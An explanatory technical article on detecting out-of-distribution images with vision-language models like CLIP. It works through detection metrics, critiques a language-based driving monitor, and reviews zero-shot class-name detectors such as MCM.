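# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by describing them in words with multimodal models

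## What it means to define "out of distribution" in words

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from those a machine-learning system was built to handle. Inputs of the expected kind are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The usual motive is safety. A food classifier should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, and a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when the scene is unlike anything in its training data. Both examples come from *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tries to unify the vocabulary of several neighbouring fields.

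For a long time, "the expected kind" meant "like the training images", and engineers built the detector from those images. Vision-language models (VLMs), which are trained on images and text together, can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. A person can therefore write down what counts as normal, such as "a clear road in daylight", and a program can score every camera image against that phrase. This kind of detector is easy to set up and understand, but it measures how well an image fits a description rather than how closely it resembles the training images.

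### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

An ordinary image classifier ends in a row of numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive shares that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Practitioners call the largest share the model's confidence. The formula reserves no share for "none of these", so a classifier for cars and trucks has to divide all of its probability between car and truck, whatever the picture shows. The exponential also exaggerates small leads. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits yields 95% confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

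In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a model trained to separate cars from trucks. Training rewards any feature that helps distinguish the two. If a dog shares some of those features with trucks, the model may confidently label it a truck, though it looks like neither vehicle. They tested 14 models, using ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images, scores based on the model's outputs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Photographs that contain several objects produce uncertain predictions even though they come from the training distribution, and such a photograph scored as more normal than a random unfamiliar one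 only about 60% of the time.

Using the features from which the network computes its logits does not necessarily help. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had not required the network to tell them apart, and a detector based on distance between features did barely better than chance.

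*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyses this mathematically for networks built from ReLUs, the most common kind of unit, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. If almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters a region and stays there, and the logits then change linearly with the multiplier. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one logit pulls ahead without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. The theorem shows that confidence doesn't have to fall with distance from the training data, though it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

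Confidence can still be useful for ranking inputs even when it is worthless as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel's main finding was that confidence is inflated everywhere but tends to be more inflated on familiar inputs. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time, even with the noise that received 91% confidence.

### Scores, thresholds and what has shifted

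That ranking is enough for detection. In nearly every method, a function S turns the image x into a single number, which the detector compares with a threshold γ.

If S(x) ≥ γ, accept x as ID; otherwise flag it as OOD.

The methods differ in how they compute the score S. Engineers commonly set the threshold γ from ID data alone, because they cannot collect unknown inputs in advance. They typically choose the value at which 95% of ID images pass. The detector then wrongly flags the other 5%, so a camera that delivers ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds, on average, on a normal road (before any smoothing over time).

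An input can differ from the expected kind through *semantic shift*, a change in what it shows, or *covariate shift*, a change in how it looks while the relevant classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives a driving example of each. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle category. Nightfall is a covariate shift because the cars and pedestrians still belong to the same classes, though the system may well recognise them less reliably. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where X stands for inputs and Y for labels, covariate shift changes only the distribution P(X), while semantic shift changes P(Y) and with it P(X).

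Covariate shift has many ordinary causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists cameras that blur, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. Another cause is a training set with gaps where collecting data would have been too dangerous or expensive.

The right response to an unusual input depends on the type of shift. None of the known labels is correct for the bicycle, so the system should decline to choose one. At night the correct labels are still among the known ones, and a good model should keep finding them. Li and colleagues argue that many users would prefer a model that copes with mild covariate shift to one that raises an alarm. The two aims can also conflict. When they trained a classifier to be unsure about a set of outlier images, it became better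 at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by more than 10%. A detector's good results on unknown objects are therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle covariate shift such as fog.

### Three measures, and one baseline to remember

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a more normal score than a random OOD input, so chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted it because it doesn't depend on a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

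Take ten images, five of each kind, with these invented scores:

| Kind of image | Scores (higher means more normal) |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.65, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

Pairing each of the five ID images with each of the five OOD images gives 25 pairs. The top three ID images score higher than all five OOD images, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 15 + 4 + 3 = 22 pairs, and AUROC is 22/25, or 88%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ID images. With only five, that means all of them, so the threshold is 0.40. Two of the five OOD images score higher than that, so FPR95 is 40%.

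So a detector whose AUROC looks good can still accept two in five unfamiliar inputs as normal. FPR95 is also very sensitive to the hardest normal images. If the last ID score drops from 0.40 to 0.15, AUROC falls to 80% while FPR95 doubles to 80%.

Some studies instead report F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. When OOD is the positive class, precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags.

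F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector with no skill can have an F1 score well above zero. Suppose half the test images are OOD and a detector flags every image. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667. This baseline changes with the proportion of OOD images. If only 1% are OOD, flagging every image gives an F1 of about 0.02. AUROC does not depend on the proportion in this way. *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Jhong and colleagues, 2024) used a half-and-half test for a driving monitor built on sentences written by the user.

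### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

Most detectors defined in words are built on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length (512 numbers in one widely used version).

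Each training batch contains N images and their N texts, which can be combined into N true pairs and N² − N false ones. Each training step adjusts both networks to make the image and text in each true pair more similar, and those in each false pair less similar. The batches had 32,768 true pairs, and therefore more than a billion false ones. Nobody had to sort the images into classes. After enough steps, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" end up close together in a shared space.

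"Close" here refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, so that only their directions affect the score. For an example with two entries instead of 512, suppose an image is (3, 4), one sentence is (4, 3) and another is (4, −3). The first sentence scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the second scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, so the image fits the first sentence far better.

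Real CLIP similarities are less clear-cut. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) found that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to every class name on a list, and that the highest similarities of ID and OOD images overlap. A single cosine similarity is therefore not the probability that a sentence is true of an image. It becomes informative when compared with the similarities for other sentences or other images.

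### Numbers a person can read

A model turns each input into a list of numbers, called a latent representation, which its later steps work on. Earlier driving monitors computed this list for many normal images and flagged a new image if its list was too far from theirs. Such a monitor may work well, but its user cannot see what it responds to. If the 37th entry rises from 0.4 to 1.8, the user cannot tell whether the weather has changed, the road surface has changed, or nothing important has. Mao and colleagues call these representations "meaningless from the user's standpoint".

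Their alternative is to write a set of sentences, compute the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, and use the results as the new list. The sentences might be "a clear road in daylight", "a road in thick fog" and "a road at night". With made-up figures, an image might become (0.21, 0.29, 0.18). Every entry has a known meaning, so a driver can see at once that the image matches the fog sentence best. Someone who cares about another condition can add a sentence for it.

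The short list is easy to read, but it retains only what the sentences describe, so if none of them mentions a fallen tree, a fallen tree may barely change the numbers. The entries can also be wrong. A high value for fog means that CLIP places the image near the fog sentence, which is good evidence of fog only if CLIP works well on images from that kind of road and camera.

### Normal according to whom

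Models like CLIP also changed the definition of OOD. An OOD input used to be one from a different distribution than the training data, but CLIP's training data are so broad that almost no input would qualify. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, therefore define the task as finding images that belong to none of the class texts the user has provided. Ming and colleagues had similarly defined ID by the task at hand rather than by CLIP's pre-training data. One of their harder tests treats dogs as ID and wolves as OOD, even though CLIP's pre-training data probably include many pictures of wolves. If the user adds "wolf" to the class texts, a photograph of a wolf becomes ID without any retraining.

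Detection therefore depends on the words, which can come from three sources. A person can write them, as a driver might describe the road conditions they expect. They can also come from a ready-made list of class names, usually put into a template such as "a photo of a dog". Ming and colleagues score images this way without training images from the task, which makes the detector *zero-shot*. Finally, a model can generate the words. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example called ZOC, which uses a text generator attached to CLIP to propose candidate names for each new image and then compares them with the known classes.

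Each source of descriptions can fail in a different way. People forget conditions or take them for granted. Class names describe objects but not weather or light, so they suit semantic shift much better than covariate shift. A model may describe an image incorrectly, in which case the detector's result is based on the wrong scene.

### Operating conditions, training data and model behaviour

A safety engineer would want to know what a detector of this kind actually guards against. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three jobs that people often run together:

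- *Operational design domain (ODD) monitoring* checks whether the system is within the written conditions, such as road type and weather, under which its designers meant it to work.
- *OOD monitoring*, in their narrower sense, checks whether the input departs from the training data, and it looks only at the input.
- *Out-of-model-scope monitoring* looks for signs of failure in the model's own internal activity or outputs.

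Under this scheme, Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score is an out-of-model-scope monitor, although it is foundational to the OOD literature. The distinction matters because a model can handle an input unlike its training data and can fail on a typical one.

Dario and colleagues tried all three on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The model erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Their ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a permitted approach cone. The OOD monitor compared simple image statistics, such as brightness and saturation, with those of the training set. The third monitor examined the numbers in the model's last layer. Each monitor alone caught errors on 4.0% to 4.6% of all images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, nearly half of the total, which suggests that they catch different errors. But they also rejected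 a further 31.1% of all images, on which the model had been right.

A second experiment added artificial fog, blur and other corruptions to the images. The written ODD for this system excludes fog, but the ODD monitor could not detect it because it used only position and attitude. The OOD monitor, which used image statistics, caught almost every error in the heaviest fog, but it also needlessly rejected two thirds of all images. A model that can compare an image with the words "no fog" seems a natural candidate for filling the gap between the written condition and the available sensors.

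A detector defined in words would fill the gap in monitoring the operational design domain (ODD), though the name "OOD detection" obscures this. It tests whether an image fits a description, and the protected model's training data don't affect the result unless the writer matched the description to them. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how being outside the ODD differs from being outside the training distribution. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but if only a few training images contain that sign, the model may never have learned it. A monitor set to "European road in daylight" would accept the rare sign and offer no protection. The same monitor would interrupt the model unnecessarily at dusk if the model drives well in those conditions.

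One way to measure how far a training set diverges from a written description is to count the examples that fall outside it. Before training their runway model, Dario and colleagues compared an existing set of 12,212 synthetic landing images with the permitted approach cone. Only 7,868 (64%) lay inside, and they discarded the rest. If they had trained on the full set, a perfect monitor of the written conditions would have flagged more than a third of the model's training images.

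## Sentences written by the user as a driving monitor

Engineers can compare a training set with a written description before a system goes into use, but a monitor in a car on the road has to judge each camera image as it arrives. Mao and colleagues proposed letting the driver describe the expected scene, such as a clear, bright and open road, and having the car treat everything else as OOD. How much the driver's description affects the alarm depends on how the detector computes the alarm from the list of sentence similarities.

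### From sentences to an alarm

Besides the sentences, the detector needs a collection of normal driving images. It works in five steps:

1. CLIP measures the cosine similarity between every normal image and every sentence. With m sentences, each image becomes a list of m numbers.
2. A program shuffles the normal images, splits them into two parts, and averages the lists from one part into a mean vector.
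3. The program measures how far each image in the other part lies from that mean.
4. It fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for quantities that cannot be negative, to these distances.
5. It sets a threshold at a chosen confidence level, such as the point below which 90% of the fitted curve lies, and compares each new image's distance with it.

A user might write the sentences "a clear road in daylight", "a road in thick fog" and "a road at night", and normal images might score (0.30, 0.20, 0.20) against them on average. The cosine similarity to that mean is 0.999 for an ordinary new image at (0.31, 0.21, 0.19) and 0.950 for a foggy image at (0.21, 0.29, 0.18). If distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, the two images are about 0.001 and 0.050 from the mean, so a threshold of 0.01 separates them.

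Mao and colleagues are inconsistent about which side of the threshold is abnormal. They use cosine similarity as the "distance", although similarity is high when two lists are close. They first treat values below the threshold as OOD, but a few lines later describe the threshold as the point "below which are normal points and above which are anomalous". At a 90% level, one rule would flag about 10% of normal images and the other about 90%. The sensible version uses 1 − cos and flags high values. This also suits the Gamma curve, because 1 − cos is half the squared distance between the two lists when both are scaled to length one, and a sum of squared, roughly normal errors approximately follows a Gamma distribution.

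The fitted threshold comes from SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that Stocco, Weiss and colleagues introduced in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). SelfOracle doesn't use words. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The autoencoder is trained only on normal drives, so it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes badly. A large difference between the original and rebuilt pixels therefore signals an anomaly. In 72 simulated drives, SelfOracle anticipated 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

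### The images still define what is normal

None of the five steps uses the driver's label of "normal" or "anomalous" for a sentence. Both kinds of sentence add an entry to the list, and the normal images determine what value that entry should have.

This means that adding a sentence to the normal set can make the monitor more likely to flag the scenes it describes. Suppose a driver is happy to drive at night and adds "a road at night" to the normal sentences, but the stored images all show noon. Noon images fit the sentence poorly, so the mean for that entry will be low. A night image will score higher on it and so be further from the mean. To get the intended result, someone would have to add night images to the normal collection. The detector is therefore not zero-shot, even though CLIP itself needs no further training.

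Cosine distance also misses a uniform drop in fit. If an image fits every sentence half as well as the average normal image, its list in the example becomes (0.15, 0.10, 0.10). This points in the same direction as the mean, so the distance is zero. A driver who writes only about clear, bright roads may therefore get no alarm when an image stops fitting any of those descriptions, because the formula produces one only if the fit falls by a larger proportion for some sentences than for others. This may partly explain why normal sentences did poorly in the experiment, though Mao and colleagues did not test it.

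### How the sentences scored

The test took place in CARLA, an open driving simulator, in a town with up to 20 self-driving vehicles. Images of clear weather at noon counted as normal. The ten shifts were rain, snow, night, bright light, fog, changed contrast, and four image corruptions labeled defocus, Gaussian, glass and motion in the results. Half the test images were normal and half were shifted, so a detector that flags everything would have an F1 of 66.7.

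The comparison included SelfOracle and three image encoders that did not use words. One was the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the normal CARLA images. The others were ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), two standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet. The results below give each method's mean over the ten shifts and the number of shifts on which it fell below 66.7.

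| Representation | Mean F1 | Shifts below 66.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet | 81.85 | 2 |
| SelfOracle | 73.67 | 5 |
| ViT | 73.35 | 2 |
| VAE | 66.82 | 8 |
| Normal sentences | 73.81 | 5 |
| Anomalous sentences | 76.90 | 3 |
| Both kinds of sentence | 73.12 | 5 |
| "2" × normal sentences | 78.24 | 2 |
| "2" × anomalous sentences | 83.56 | 0 |
| "2" × both kinds | 79.79 | 3 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the language-based representation performs better than the traditional representation of a vision encoder. Their results support this for the VAE, and mostly for ViT. But of the 24 representations they tried that included language, some of them combined with image features, only the doubled anomalous sentences beat ResNet's mean. They also chose that representation using the same test data they scored it on, which favours a method with 24 attempts over a method with one.

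The best language representation beat ResNet by a mean of 1.71 points across the ten shifts, but this lead depends heavily on the Gaussian corruption, where it scored 93.95 against ResNet's 69.43. Without that shift, ResNet would have the higher mean, at 83.2 against 82.4. The language representation won on six of the ten shifts, but ResNet was far better on fog (82.01 against 69.17), which is one of the conditions a driver would most naturally describe in words.

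It is also unclear what the "2" means. Mao and colleagues explain that "3v" means the image vector v scaled to three times its normal length, but they never explain a doubled language vector. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it doesn't change if every number in the vector is doubled or if the vector is joined to a copy of itself. Yet the mean for anomalous sentences rises from 76.90 to 83.56, and the score on motion corruption from 62.84 to 95.01. Perhaps "2" means twice as many sentences, which would fit the gains of 4 to 7 points in all three language-only cases. If it means a doubled or repeated vector, the gains must come from something else, such as differences between runs, and a lead of 1.71 points then means very little.

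The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a worthless detector and a potentially useful one could both produce them. Normal sentences scored 63.96 on rain and 64.45 on motion corruption, both below the score for flagging every image. A detector that flags 90% of images at random would have an F1 of 64.3, as would one that catches 52% of shifted images and falsely flags only 10% of normal ones. Precision and recall would distinguish the two, but Mao and colleagues report only F1.

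### Adding words to image features

Besides testing language alone, Mao and colleagues combined the sentence similarities with an ordinary image vector, either adding the two or appending one to the other. The average F1 was nearly the same for both methods, at 75.03 for the three representations made by adding and 75.06 for the 15 made by appending image features. These figures don't support the paper's claim that adding barely helps and that appending "dramatically enhances" F1. No combination of words and image features reached ResNet's 81.85.

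They also found that a 1:3 length ratio of language to image features worked best. Averaged over the three versions of the language vector, this ratio did score highest, at 76.3 against 75.9 for 1:5. But normal sentences did best with four copies of the image vector, and anomalous sentences with one. The lead is less than half a point and there is no consistent pattern behind it, so it is a weak basis for choosing a ratio.

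Combining the vectors makes the result harder to interpret, whatever its effect on F1. Adding them mixes an image feature with no known meaning into an entry that used to measure similarity to a fog sentence. Appending them keeps the fog entry intact, but the alarm then also depends on many numbers that people can't interpret.

### What the driver gains, and what the driver must know

When the language-only version raises an alarm, a program could show the user which entries changed most, such as fog and daylight in the invented example. A developer might reasonably accept an F1 score a few points lower to have this information.

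There is less evidence that users can control what the monitor flags by writing its sentences. Mao and colleagues used the same sentences for all ten shifts and did not involve any drivers. A direct test would change the sentences, keep the images fixed, and check whether the alarms matched what the writer intended. The night-driving example suggests that the alarms sometimes would not match.

Sentences describing anomalies did better than sentences describing normal conditions, by 3.1 points in the single version and 5.3 in the doubled version. This makes sense, because a sentence about snow gives the detector an entry that rises when snow appears. But the user has to think of snow in advance. OOD detection is most valuable for conditions that nobody anticipated, and a list of known anomalies gives no assurance about those. Someone who can already name the dangerous conditions could also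 collect images of them and train an ordinary classifier.

All six language-only representations scored between 63 and 68 on rain, while SelfOracle scored 88.03. Mao and colleagues attribute this weakness to using the same sentences for every scene and suggest developing different sets for different scenes. But a car would need to detect rain before it could select the rain sentences, unless the driver selected them by hand.

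The simulator limits the conclusions further. All ten shifts changed the weather, light or image quality, so the experiment didn't test whether the monitor detects a fallen tree or an unfamiliar vehicle. The normal condition was also unusually narrow. On a real road, normal driving includes low sun, shadows, tunnels and dirty lenses, which spread out the normal distances and leave less room for a threshold between normal and shifted images. CLIP was trained on internet images, so its similarities for rendered streets may differ from those for real camera images.

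### The same idea without the sentences

Mao and colleagues did not test CLIP's image vectors without sentences, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of the words. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested detectors of this kind, mostly on real road images, in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They encoded a perception system's training images with a large pre-trained image model and measured how typical each new image was of the resulting vectors. Their simplest score is the cosine similarity between a new image's vector and the mean training vector, which is the Florida method without the language step.

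With CLIP's largest ResNet, that simple score reached an AUROC of 93% on photographs of unexpected objects lying in the road. FPR95 was 27%, so the detector accepted more than a quarter of the hazardous scenes as normal. Keser and colleagues got better results by replacing the mean with a density model, which learns how the training vectors are distributed. The best was a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map from the training vectors' distribution to a standard normal distribution, where density is easy to calculate.

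One test combined the flow with the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. On street scenes with artificially inserted objects, the mean-based score wrongly accepted 82% of the objects and the flow 2%. A single mean vector is a crude summary of normal driving, since the average of a motorway and a narrow street may resemble neither. The Florida detector also reduces normal driving to a single mean, so some of its weakness may have nothing to do with language.

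Weather changes were detected better when they were more visible. The flow with Grounding DINO detected dense artificial fog perfectly but accepted 36% of images with the lightest fog. It was nearly perfect on artificial rain with drops on the lens, but it accepted about 35% of images with real rain and no drops on the lens.

Keser and colleagues also report results that may help explain why ResNet did so well in CARLA. They compared CLIP's ResNet-50 with an ordinary one trained on ImageNet, using the same type of density model for both. The ordinary network had a higher AUROC on dense fog (92% against 85%) and artificial rain (94% against 85%), but CLIP's version did better on unexpected objects (90% against 76%). The CARLA test contained only changes of appearance, not unexpected objects, so it probably favored ResNet over CLIP.

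Their monitor also tracked actual errors to some extent. They took a model that had learned to label every pixel in German street scenes and ran it on Indian ones. Its overlap with the correct labels was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The gain is modest given that three quarters of the images were discarded, but it connects the monitor's score to the system's performance, which the CARLA experiment did not test. The method gives a driver no way to adjust it or to learn what triggered an alarm.

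### Written sentences on real roads and in later simulations

Later studies of written driving descriptions mostly compare each image with two opposing sets of sentences and don't use a mean over normal images. This removes the problem with the labels, because an image that better fits the danger sentences gets a higher danger score by construction. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, subtracted an image's similarity to a phrase such as "normal driving scene" from its similarity to a hazard phrase. They applied this to about 200 real dashcam videos of unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road, and added ordinary footage until about half the frames showed no hazard.

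The monitor also needed thresholds for raising an alarm. Greer and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.001 and kept the ones that best matched the times when human annotators had marked a hazard. They set a separate threshold for each of seven kinds of hazard, plus one for a general hazard prompt. A driver can write a new sentence in seconds but is unlikely to have labelled videos to tune its threshold. The CLIP models in *Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Elhenawy, Ashqar and colleagues, 2025) also relied on labels, reaching an F1 of 91.1% at classifying scenes in a collection of real driving videos only after further training on the task.

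Degrading an image can also reverse the verdict. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, scored 2,000 real road photographs against six hazard phrases and five normal ones, then degraded the photographs in seven ways. The verdict changed in 14.4% of cases on average and in 24.2% under motion blur. Most of the changes under motion blur went from hazard to normal, so the monitor raised fewer alarms on blurred images. Covering part of the image mainly changed verdicts from normal to hazard. Richards had no labels for the true hazards, so these figures measure consistency rather than accuracy.

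The explanations were less stable than the decisions about whether a hazard was present. Under motion blur, the best-matching hazard phrase stayed the same in only 30.6% of images. A monitor might therefore correctly keep warning of a hazard while its displayed explanation changed from a cyclist to road debris. This instability weakens the case for transparency more directly than a low F1 does.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, investigated what such a score responds to. They recorded simulated racing cars and compared each frame with four captions about safe driving and four about danger. The difference between the two groups began to fall about twenty steps before a collision, as a useful early warning would. However, the fall was large when the nearest hazard was far away and too small to distinguish from zero when a hazard was close. Negating the safe captions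 changed almost nothing, but replacing them with captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect.

They conclude that the score mainly measures whether the image resembles a racing car on a track, the scene that most of the captions share. A car about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the resemblance drops. This is reasonable for a general OOD monitor, which should detect unusual views. It is less helpful to a driver who wants to single out one danger, because the setting described in a sentence may affect the score more than the danger does.

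Better driving does not prove that the score detects hazards either. In another simulator, Tetteh and Fleming trained driving agents with a reward bonus that depended on the CLIP score. These agents had a catastrophe rate of 19.2%, compared with 28.1% without the bonus. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the score with the same value for every camera image, the rate was 17.6%.

The Florida group's more recent monitor returned to reconstruction error, the signal that SelfOracle uses. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested it on a small physical car under darkness, blur, disturbed steering and delayed processing, and it reached a mean AUROC of 83%. It even detected the steering and delay faults, because the car drifted off course and the camera view became unusual. They leave it to future work to use vision-language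 models to catch changes in meaning that pixel errors miss, such as an out-of-place object.

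## Class names as the definition of normal

An image classifier's class names already describe its normal inputs in words. Ming and colleagues used these names to build a zero-shot detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which has become the usual baseline for later detectors built on CLIP.

### From a list of names to a score

For K known classes, MCM works as follows:

1. A program writes each class name into a template, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and CLIP turns the K texts into vectors. This only has to happen once.
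2. CLIP turns a new image into a vector, and the program computes its cosine similarity s with each text.
3. The program divides the similarities by a number τ, called the temperature, and applies a softmax.
4. The largest share is the normality score.

S_MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score with class names in place of a trained final layer. The best-fitting name is also the predicted label.

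Suppose the classes are dog, car and boat. A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.18, and a photograph of a piano 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20. At a temperature of 1, the dog scores 1.323 / (1.323 + 1.221 + 1.197) = 0.354 and the piano scores 0.337. At 0.01, the temperature CLIP uses for classification, the dog scores 0.9996 and the piano scores 0.665.

At temperature 1, both scores are barely above one third, the lowest possible with three classes, but a threshold of 0.345 would still separate the two images. The lowest possible score with K classes is 1/K, so adding or removing a name shifts every score. Ming and colleagues' claim that a new task requires only the names of its classes is true of the score, but finding the threshold that 95% of ID images pass also requires ID images.

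### What the temperature changes

The low temperature separates the dog and the piano far more widely, so it may seem odd that Ming and colleagues chose 1. The reason becomes clearer when two names on the list are close in meaning. Take the classes husky, malamute and car, with these invented similarities:

| Image | Similarities | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Husky (ID) | 0.30, 0.29, 0.10 | 0.356 | 0.731 |
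| Piano (OOD) | 0.22, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.343 | 0.976 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the score depends almost entirely on how far the best-matching name leads the second-best. The husky's lead is only 0.01 because "malamute" fits it nearly as well, so the piano looks more normal. At a temperature of 1, the exponential is almost a straight line over such small differences, so the score depends on the best match's lead over the average of all the names. That lead is 0.07 for the husky and 0.03 for the piano, so the husky looks more normal. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, so close neighbours are common.

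Ming and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. A score based only on the best name's lead over the runner-up wrongly accepted 89% of OOD images on their ImageNet test, compared with 43% for MCM. They also found that temperatures from 0.5 to 100 worked about equally well. The drawback is that MCM ignores how strongly the best name fits in absolute terms, as De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*.

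### The theoretical case for the softmax

A simpler detector would skip the softmax and compare the highest similarity directly with a threshold. Ming and colleagues give a condition under which MCM wrongly accepts no more OOD images than this simpler detector. They assume that an OOD image's second-highest similarity s₂ exceeds the average of all its similarities except the highest by less than some small δ, which formalizes the observation that an OOD image fits all the names about equally badly.

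Let s₁ be the image's highest similarity and γ the MCM threshold. MCM accepts the image when Σ exp((s_i − s₁)/τ) is below 1/γ. Because exp(a) is never less than 1 + a, acceptance implies that the leads of s₁ over the other similarities add up to more than (K − 1/γ)τ. By the assumption, the same leads add up to less than (K − 1)(s₁ − s₂ + δ). So any OOD image that MCM accepts must satisfy

s₁ > s₂ − δ + τ(K − 1/γ) / (K − 1)

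If the right-hand side is at least γ₀, the threshold of the simpler detector, then that detector would have accepted the image too. This is the case when τ is larger than

T = γ(K − 1)(γ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kγ − 1)

For 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimate from their plots that γ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03, s₂ = 0.23 and γ = 0.011. These values give T ≈ 0.65, so a temperature of 1 satisfies the condition.

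The check is fragile, though, because the threshold γ is only just above its minimum of 0.01 and the denominator depends on the difference. If γ were 0.0106, which also rounds to 0.011, T would be 1.05 and the guarantee would fail. Raising the temperature wouldn't help much, because γ would move closer to 0.01 and T would rise too. The assumption is least plausible for the hardest images. For example, a wolf may fit dozens of dog names fairly well, which makes δ larger. With δ = 0.08, T would be 1.2.

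In *△Energy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a rival score, which is how far log Σ exp(s_j/τ) falls when the image's highest similarity is set to zero. They prove that its false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if the highest similarity is at most 0.69τ. CLIP's similarities, usually 0.1 to 0.3, easily meet this condition at a temperature of 1. But the theorem assumes the same threshold for both scores, and under its condition the new score is always lower than MCM (0.09 instead of 0.354 for the dog). Fewer ID images therefore pass the threshold as well, and the theorem doesn't show which score is better when 95% of them have to pass under each.

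### The 2022 results

The main experiment used the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from two collections called SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures. Ming and colleagues left out categories that overlapped with ImageNet's. These are averages over the four sets:

| Method | Trained on ImageNet | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Highest similarity, no softmax | No | 69.1 | 83.6 |
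| MCM | No | 42.7 | 90.8 |
| MCM with a larger CLIP | No | 38.2 | 91.5 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features, softmax confidence | Yes | 59.9 | 82.0 |
| The same classifier, energy score | Yes | 35.9 | 92.3 |

MCM beat several detectors that needed training, as Ming and colleagues emphasise, but the energy score, which is log Σ exp(z_j) over the classifier's logits z, did better with the same CLIP features. Its FPR95 was 29.4% with the larger CLIP. The class names were still clearly useful. When Ming and colleagues instead represented each class by the average of its training images and used a standard distance measure, AUROC was only 73.1%.

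Performance was much worse with longer lists of class names. FPR95 was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes, 32.6% with 100 and 42.7% with all 1,000. The softmax helped mainly on ImageNet's varied lists. On narrow lists, such as pet breeds or car models, the highest similarity alone worked about as well.

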